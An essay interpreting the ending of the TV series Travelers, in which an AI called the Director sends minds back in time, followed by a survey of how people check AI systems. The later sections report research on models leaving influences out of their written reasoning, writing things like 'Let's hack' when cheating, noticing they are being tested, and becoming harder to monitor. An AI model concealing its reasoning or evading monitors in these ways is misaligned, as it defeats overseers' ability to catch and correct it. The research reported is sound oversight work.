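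| Traveler 001, in the last episode | Nothing the Director did made any difference | Hates the Director and is pretending to be somebody else |
| MacLaren, in the last episode | Humans are nearly extinct, and the programme has not improved their chances | The Director's most loyal agent, so his bad news counts for more |

TV Tropes gives the milder version of what 4024 says. In the same episode, Philip bets on five horses that he remembers winning and only three win, which hints that history has shifted. The survival of Shelter 41 is still the clearest good news. Doux Reviews' *Travelers Season Three Review* (2018) notes that by season 3 the characters are saying aloud that the programme doesn't seem to be working.

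One reason, given in the episode "Archive", is that the Director's greatest success, diverting Helios, made a new catastrophe possible. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 8* (2019) recounts that two physicists, Samantha Burns and Amanda Myers, are alive only because Helios missed. They have worked out the theory for a singularity engine, which would draw power from a rotating singularity, like those at the centre of black holes. Philip says the engine would be 29 percent efficient, compared with 0.08 percent for a nuclear power plant. He also says that in twenty years it would release a burst of gamma rays, killing 1.4 billion people within hours and stripping away the ozone layer.

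The Director sends Traveler 7189, the mathematician in the serial killer's body, to take Burns through the equations, and she agrees not to publish. A viewer on MetaFilter objected that someone else could make the same discovery, and asked why the travelers didn't help her find a safe version of the engine. It's a good objection, and it applies to much of the Grand Plan, because the Director is good at removing a particular bomb, seed or asteroid but seldom changes the conditions that produce the next one.

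### Why failure and slow success look alike

This bad news doesn't prove that the plan was failing. To judge it, a traveler would have to compare the future he left with the one that would have existed if nobody had gone back. Almost no traveler can do this, because nearly all of them grew up in a history that earlier travelers had already altered. Metawitches points out that 001 is the exception. He left first, so he remembers the original future and can ask recent arrivals how theirs differs. But his judgment may be unreliable, since he is a torturer with a grudge against the Director.

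News from the future is also biased, because travelers come only from futures bad enough to need the programme. If the plan succeeded completely, nobody would come back to report it, which is why MacLaren took the team's continued existence after Helios as a bad sign. Agents of a plan that was working would therefore still hear bad news until it succeeded.

Real progress could also be invisible for a long time. Suppose humanity faces five separate disasters, each with an 80 percent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 percent. If the Director prevents one disaster, the chance rises to 0.16 percent. If it prevents three, the chance is still only 4 percent, and if it prevents four, 20 percent. Nearly every newcomer would describe a ruined world until the Director had dealt with the last threat. They would also describe a ruined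 world if the Director created a new disaster each time it prevented one.

MacLaren's account of the collapse suggests a third possibility. He tells Stevenson, the head of the FBI, that unstoppable climate change led to mass migration and famine, that melting ice released ancient viruses, and that governments fell and fought over what was left until nuclear winter came. In this account, each disaster helps to cause the next, and none requires an asteroid impact. That would explain why stopping Helios changed so little, although MacLaren says he doesn't know the reason.

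### The archives and Protocol Omega

Near the end of season 3, the Faction attacks the archives that supply the Director's knowledge of the past. The archives store data in blood. MacLaren explains that travelers transfuse this blood into known ancestors of people who will survive into the Director's time, so the data can outlast every library and computer. The Faction destroys the London archive with a nuclear bomb made from the uranium it stole in "U235". An hour later, a second bomb destroys the Shanghai archive while travelers try to disarm it.

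The third bomb is in Seattle, locked in a vault with David, whom the Faction has shot and left for dead. According to Metawitches, nanites from the bags of blood he was holding have leaked into his wounds and revived him. Trevor talks him through disarming the bomb. David cuts a wire, but the bomb starts anyway, and MacLaren tells him to pull out the core with both hands. He does, saving about 50,000 people but exposing himself to a lethal dose of radiation. The Faction then detonates its Moscow bomb early. Rowles (2018), in *'Travelers' Season 3 (and That Ending, Explained)*, counts four bombed cities, but the scene-by-scene recaps describe explosions in only three.

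Marcy is sure the Director will send doctors for David, and she shouts at the camera above his bed that it saved her and MacLaren. She asks why it wouldn't also save a man who had saved thousands of people without swearing an oath, but no doctors come.

As he dies, David imagines himself at home, asking the team why they didn't just tell people what was going to go wrong. The imagined MacLaren answers that people in the twenty-first century made the mess and the travelers are cleaning it up. "But it's our mess," David says. "We should be the ones to fix it." Rowles agrees, arguing that the programme failed because only people in the present can preserve the planet for those who come later. This argument is persuasive about climate change, which no team of five can stop, but less so about an asteroid that astronomers would have found too late.

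Marcy tells David she loves him. He answers "Protocol Omega", the Director's last message, and dies.

MacLaren tells Stevenson that the Director will no longer intervene, perhaps because history is now on the best available path. Yates says it could also be because nothing can save the future, and MacLaren agrees. Three cities are burning, which makes success hard to believe in. Seattle's archive is the only one left, and the clean-up crew doesn't know whether radiation has ruined the blood in it. Metawitches proposes another reason, that the Director had to leave before 001 could corrupt it. In that case, it might have left a timeline it still thought worth saving.

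The travelers don't know what to do with their freedom. MacLaren wants to keep hunting 001. Boyd, a traveler who works as a police officer, replies that inventing their own missions would make them no different from the Faction. Carly wonders whether they should have stayed in the domes, fallen in love and had children. MacLaren can't see the appeal of living on yeast and recycled water.

### Marcy's death and the missiles

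Traveler 001, still posing as Jeff, visits Marcy with a box of tea and gives himself away by saying the Director took his wife from him too. She throws boiling water in his face, but his men overpower her and take her to the laboratory that houses Ilsa, the AI through which the Director has been speaking. They have already murdered Ilsa's creator, Teslia, and drugged Grace.

001 wants the backdoor code in Marcy's brain, which he says would let him disable the Director permanently, so that the future will belong to humanity. Marcy answers that he means the Faction, with him in charge, and he agrees. She seizes a gun, kills one of his men and then shoots herself to keep the code from him. When a reader asked why she didn't shoot 001 instead, Metawitches replied that the rest of the Faction would still have come after her, and that with David dead she had little left to live for.

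001 complains that the other way will take much longer. He transfers his mind into Ilsa and then spreads it across computers worldwide, where it can wait centuries for somebody to build the Director. Den of Geek's *Travelers Season 3 Ending Explained* calls this "ironic in the extreme" because the movement against rule by a machine ends up with a leader just as dictatorial and artificial.

Meanwhile MacLaren is on a video call from the FBI, offering the Russian and Chinese leaders future technology in return for peace. They blame the United States for the bombs. Then new minds overwrite them in front of him, and others overwrite the American president, cabinet and congressional leaders. Russia and China launch their missiles. MacLaren thinks 001 now controls the future and sent the new minds, and that the generals were following standing orders to fire if anyone took over their leaders. It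 isn't clear that the Faction wanted this war. Metawitches suggests that the Faction either didn't know about the standing orders or had members who welcomed another mass killing.

### MacLaren's message

MacLaren, Philip, Trevor and Yates reach the laboratory with minutes to spare. Philip, who has been seeing other timelines for weeks, now sees only one, which will end unless somebody goes back to before 001 arrived.

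Trevor objects that nobody can arrive earlier than the most recent traveler. Grace answers that the rule applies to journeys of 431 years. The disturbance in space-time is proportional to the distance traveled, so a jump of 17 years causes about 4 percent as much disturbance as one of 431 years. She thinks 20 years would be safe. The laboratory has 001's transfer machine, and the Director has recently loaded an enormous program into Ilsa that can run it.

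They still need a host. MacLaren knows where his own host was at three o'clock on August 18, 2001, because that is when the original MacLaren met Kat. The host is young, healthy and 17 years from his recorded death. MacLaren admits he will end the man's life early, and hopes to give those years back to somebody else.

He arrives beside Kat on a rocky shore, where she is waiting for her fiancé, John, who is an hour late. He encourages her to give John another chance and walks away. A few weeks later he hands Samantha Burns an envelope marked "HELIOS". On the morning of September 11, he sits down at the stockbroker's computer in the World Trade Center, before 001 is due to arrive, and emails the Director, "TRAVELER PROGRAM WILL FAIL. DO NOT SEND 001."

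On a city bus, David meets the original Marcy, a nurse whom 001 never injured. Finally, a screen shows that version one of the programme has failed and version two is beginning.

### Failure, lesson or simulation?

On the simplest reading, the Director failed. Its screen marks version one "FAIL", and Rowles concludes that MacLaren's email erases everything in the first three seasons. If so, nobody is left behind in 2018, because that 2018 never happens. Everyone still loses 17 years of their lives, and many children born after 2001 may never exist. MacLaren decides this for billions of people without asking them, though missiles were already in the air and most of them had little time left to live.

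Trevor is more hopeful about the Director, though not about everyone else. Given the number of possible revisions, he says, it has "probably abandoned millions of timelines", and there is probably a version of the team in most of them. On this view, the Director learns by abandoning histories that go wrong, but it can learn only from what it remembers. Each failed attempt in "17 Minutes" left footage behind, whereas MacLaren's return erases 17 years of footage. If the Director depends on records, version two starts with an eight-word email that doesn't mention the engine, the Faction or the hosts with bad hearts, although MacLaren had more than three weeks to write a longer one. The best surviving record of version one is MacLaren himself, if he gets out of the tower.

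The label "version one" is also hard to reconcile with Trevor's reference to millions of timelines, unless he counts every small revision as a separate timeline. Metawitches asks what he means by "timeline", and he never explains.

If he is right that abandoned timelines carry on, the ending is much darker. Yates goes outside to look at the sky, and the missiles land. MacLaren has saved a different world, which doesn't help the people in hers. A million abandoned timelines with 7.6 billion people in each would contain 7.6 quadrillion lives, counting every version of a person separately. The Director would be using whole populations as practice, and in this case leaving them to a war its own programme helped to cause.

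Den of Geek reports a theory, popular on Reddit, that the whole series was a simulation and that the Director ran through version one in nanoseconds before sending anybody back. The theory appeals to viewers because a simulation can restart at any point, whatever the rule about arrivals. But the episode already solves that problem, because Grace explains how MacLaren gets around the rule. If the theory were true and simulated people could feel, the Director would have created billions of people and put them through a nuclear war to test a plan. If they couldn't feel anything, David would never have suffered and nobody in the failed version would have been saved.

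In *Let's Talk About Season 4 of Netflix's 'Travelers'*, Rowles complains that a Director able to restart until it gets everything right would leave the series without stakes. That ability is also a danger in the plan itself, because a planner that expects unlimited attempts has less reason to be careful with any one of them.

### Who corrected the Director?

MacLaren goes back to 2001 without orders. Philip has the idea, Trevor tests it, Grace explains why it could work, and MacLaren knows the time and place only because Kat had been questioning him about how they met. The Director couldn't have made this correction from the future, because any mind it sent would have had to arrive later than those it had already sent. It needed somebody in 2018 to decide that the programme should never have started in this form.

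Grace gives the Director more of the credit. She says it stayed silent because it knew they would think of this, and that it sent them what they needed. She isn't the most reliable judge of the Director, since she has just admitted that she told 001 everything because she assumed it would stop him. But the program in Ilsa is good evidence for her claim. The Director began uploading it the night before David died, and it is hard to see what else it was for. If the Director had planned the jump, it also chose not to tell anyone, and Marcy died without knowing there was any hope.

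The Director that reads the email deserves credit as well. It has not sent anybody yet, but a traveler must have written the message, because an ordinary person in 2001 would know nothing about the programme, 001 or the Director's address. The Director has no evidence that he was right, but it accepts the bad news anyway, apparently without argument, which few of its agents ever managed to do.

MacLaren wrote that the traveler programme would fail, and the Director responds by starting another one. It accepts that a method has failed but doesn't seem to consider whether it should be rewriting history at all. The ending therefore supports human judgement about when to stop more strongly than the Director's, although MacLaren could not have acted on that judgement without the Director's help.

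### Did the team do more harm than good?

Before MacLaren leaves, Yates tells him that the travelers didn't stop the collapse of civilisation and that, if anything, they "sped it up". Den of Geek summarises this as Yates accusing the team of doing more harm than good.

Yates is right that the travelers caused this collapse, but probably wrong that they brought it forward by much. Travelers refined the uranium in the Faction's bombs to keep the Director running. The Faction and 001 both came from the future, and the missiles were launched because minds from the future had replaced the leaders of three countries. But Den of Geek dates the asteroid's impact to 2018 as well, so without the travelers, waves would have flooded the east coast at roughly the same time. The programme seems to have replaced one catastrophe with another, and nobody in the series counts the dead from either.

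Doux Reviews goes further and asks whether the Traveler programme created the terrible future. That seems unlikely, because the world was already ruined when Traveler 001 left it, before anyone had changed the past.

The plan clearly harmed some people. Den of Geek says David may be better off in the new history, even though the woman on the bus isn't the Marcy he loved. The original Marcy is certainly better off. But Den of Geek doubts that version two can do much better, since the envelope deals with Helios and does nothing about climate change.

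Brad Wright, the series' creator, described how he might have continued the story in answers to fans on Reddit in December 2022, which The Companion collected in *Brad Wright on Amazon’s New Stargate* (2022). He said he would still love to make a "version 2 someday". In his outline, the letter leads Burns to stop Helios and keeps her from inventing the singularity engine. MacLaren then introduces Carly to the FBI, gets Philip off heroin and befriends David and Marcy. He also stops Trevor from dying in the fight that made him a host in version one.

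## How do people check real AI systems whose reasoning they cannot follow?

Nobody on MacLaren's team can follow the Director's calculations, and by 2026 many people were relying on real AI systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow either. People can check such a system's answers, track how accurate its predictions are, or read the reasoning it writes down. These methods help show which checks the Director's agents lack, although the last season of *Travelers* came out in 2018, before such systems existed, and the series wasn't trying to predict them.

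### Checking the answer

Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find. In the program Lean, introduced in 2013, a mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. This addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026) that users have to trust only a small core of the program and that other people can check a finished proof independently. The check therefore works even if whoever wrote the proof was careless or dishonest.

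In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI, about 45 percent of them with some code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. It withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this matches the statement in the paper.

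The post illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way of writing it in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Lean would reject any proof of it but accepts the statement itself. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code checks only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the post gives no reason to think that the remaining checks will fail.

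Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, in Lean. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them, roughly 2 percent, contain the definitions a reader needs to know what Axiom proved.

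The travelers almost never get anything like this. An order to save Congressman Bishop or leave Aleksander with his kidnappers comes with no argument, and the goal behind it, a better future, is too vague to state as a theorem. The best exception is Samantha Burns, the physicist who agreed not to publish her work on the singularity engine. After going through the equations, she could see the danger without trusting the Director or even knowing much about it. Derek, the doctor who made the Faction's virus, trusted the person who sent him the formula, though he could have checked it in the same way.

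### Keeping score

Most important questions don't have proofs, but people can check an AI's predictions by recording them and waiting for the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI programs estimate the chances of future events and receive scores once the results are known. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

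Metaculus runs a separate series that compares bots with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the lead that a team of professionals had over the best bots in each round, in points per question.

| Round | Professionals' lead | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
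| April–June 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 percent of the time. But people still have to choose their bots carefully, because the summer team had only the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

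A long enough record like this lets people trust a forecaster without knowing how it thinks. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in the spring round. The number of questions matters because a good score on only a few can be luck. If every question had a yes-or-no answer, someone guessing by coin toss would have a 19 percent chance of getting at least four of five questions right, but less than one chance in 1,000 of getting at least 60 percent of 297 right.

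The travelers can partly check the Director, since they can see Philip's horses win. But their orders also depend on predictions of what would happen if somebody acted differently. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts these conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, even though he thinks the best of them now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. His example is how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such a forecast is hard to score because, if the Democrats win, nobody can see how the market would have done if they had lost.

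The order to kill Aleksander shows how bad this problem can get. It depended on a forecast of what the boy would do if he lived, and if MacLaren had fired, the forecast could never have been proved wrong. The Director can check such forecasts much better than its agents can, because it can sometimes see what happens when people act differently on the same morning, as it does in "17 Minutes". But if the Director tracks how accurate its conditional forecasts are, it doesn't publish the results, and no one else tracks them.

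### Reading the reasoning

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This resembles what the travelers want from the Director, but it helps people check an AI only if it includes what actually influenced the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers slipped six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Young (2026) describes this design in *Lie to Me* and repeats it on more models. In Anthropic's test, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning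 that included it, so the models weren't just being brief. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each kind of hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. A model's size didn't predict its rate, but the kind of hint made a large difference.

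| What the hint tells the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden tags on the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth kind of hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Young left this hint out of the comparison because it changed very few answers.

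These percentages depend partly on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young thinks his hints were more explicit and his judge more generous, and the model may have changed. A second way of grading the same answers raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. But by any of these measures, models often leave out something that changed their answer.

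Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would read. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 percent of the time and the final answer only 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The travelers are like a user who sees only the final answer. A messenger tells them what to do, but the reasoning behind the order stays in the future. Even when the Director explains itself, as it does to Grace after her trial, the explanation is written for her and may leave out as much as those final answers did.

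Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's written reasoning is worthwhile even though it is incomplete. Models that cheat on a task often first write something as blunt as "Let's hack", which an automatic monitor can catch. The models behind most leading AI systems can also do only a limited number of reasoning steps internally before they produce the next piece of text, so on a hard enough problem they have to use the text as working memory. A plan that needs long reasoning should therefore leave traces in the text, which people can read by default.

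Korbak and colleagues warn in the same paper that this advantage is fragile. Developers who reward reasoning for looking good may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Heavier training on results alone could make the text drift away from readable English, and new designs might let models reason in numbers without writing anything. Even now, dangerous acts that need little thought may leave no trace in the written reasoning. The researchers therefore caution against treating harmless-looking reasoning as strong evidence that a model is safe.

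Research from 2026 makes their worry look better founded. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this weakness as reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it. By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Korbak also worked on, found that stronger base models are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that further training can improve models' control over the reasoning they do write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. On December 2, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, from its own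 tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

### Testing before and during use

Even so, researchers can test a real AI system in ways that no traveler can test the Director. The hint experiments depend on asking a model the same question twice, with one detail changed, and comparing the answers. MacLaren gets one order and can't ask again, so he can't find out whether the Director would still have ordered him onto the plane if Bishop had been a less useful politician.

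People also test real AI systems before releasing them and monitor them afterwards. According to AISI, one advanced AI usually reviews another's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it causes harm. This doesn't always work, and AI agents have misbehaved in several incidents, including one during AISI's own testing. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which may change how they act. Outsiders can at least study these failures, whereas the travelers learn about the Director's errors mainly by living in the wrong bodies.

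Outside evaluators may soon have much more access to AI companies. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants leading AI companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. In *Travelers*, Grace is the nearest equivalent to an evaluator, but she is hardly independent. The twenty-first-century public can't evaluate the Director at all, because the programme depends on people not knowing that the Director exists.

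### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The travelers' society let an AI govern it. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever do something similar. Axios reported on the argument on November 25. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei has often spoken in favor of human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

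Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems might one day run an economy by distributing resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in humans, perhaps basing those judgments on human values.

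His rivals had publicly taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", though he was predicting this more than recommending it.

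Amodei answered the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a ruler's efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. Amodei cited his past support for democratic oversight, but *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks about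 turning decisions over to AI.

Amodei also accused his competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. The charge has some force, but it also applies to Anthropic, since all these companies sell systems that automate more and more work. Amodei said that letting AI build its successors too autonomously may need limits, while his company reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of its code in September.

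The two sides disagree less about governance than they seem to. Castro reports that earlier that month Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea". The harder disagreement is over where a task ends and governing begins. Driving is a task, but distributing a society's resources is surely governing, even if an AI does it one payment at a time. The Director's work is similarly hard to classify, because each mission is a task and together the missions determine who lives.

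People who favour handing over some decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars. They argue that it makes sense for people to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. This is a good argument about driving, because cars make enormous numbers of trips and the outcome of each is soon clear. It is much weaker for governing a society, where there are few comparable cases and the results can take decades. Amodei replies that efficiency can't make up for a lack of legitimacy, an objection that would still apply if an AI had an excellent record.

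The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". This could happen without anyone voting to hand over control. People could keep the formal right to decide about money, politics and science while depending on analysis that none of them could check.
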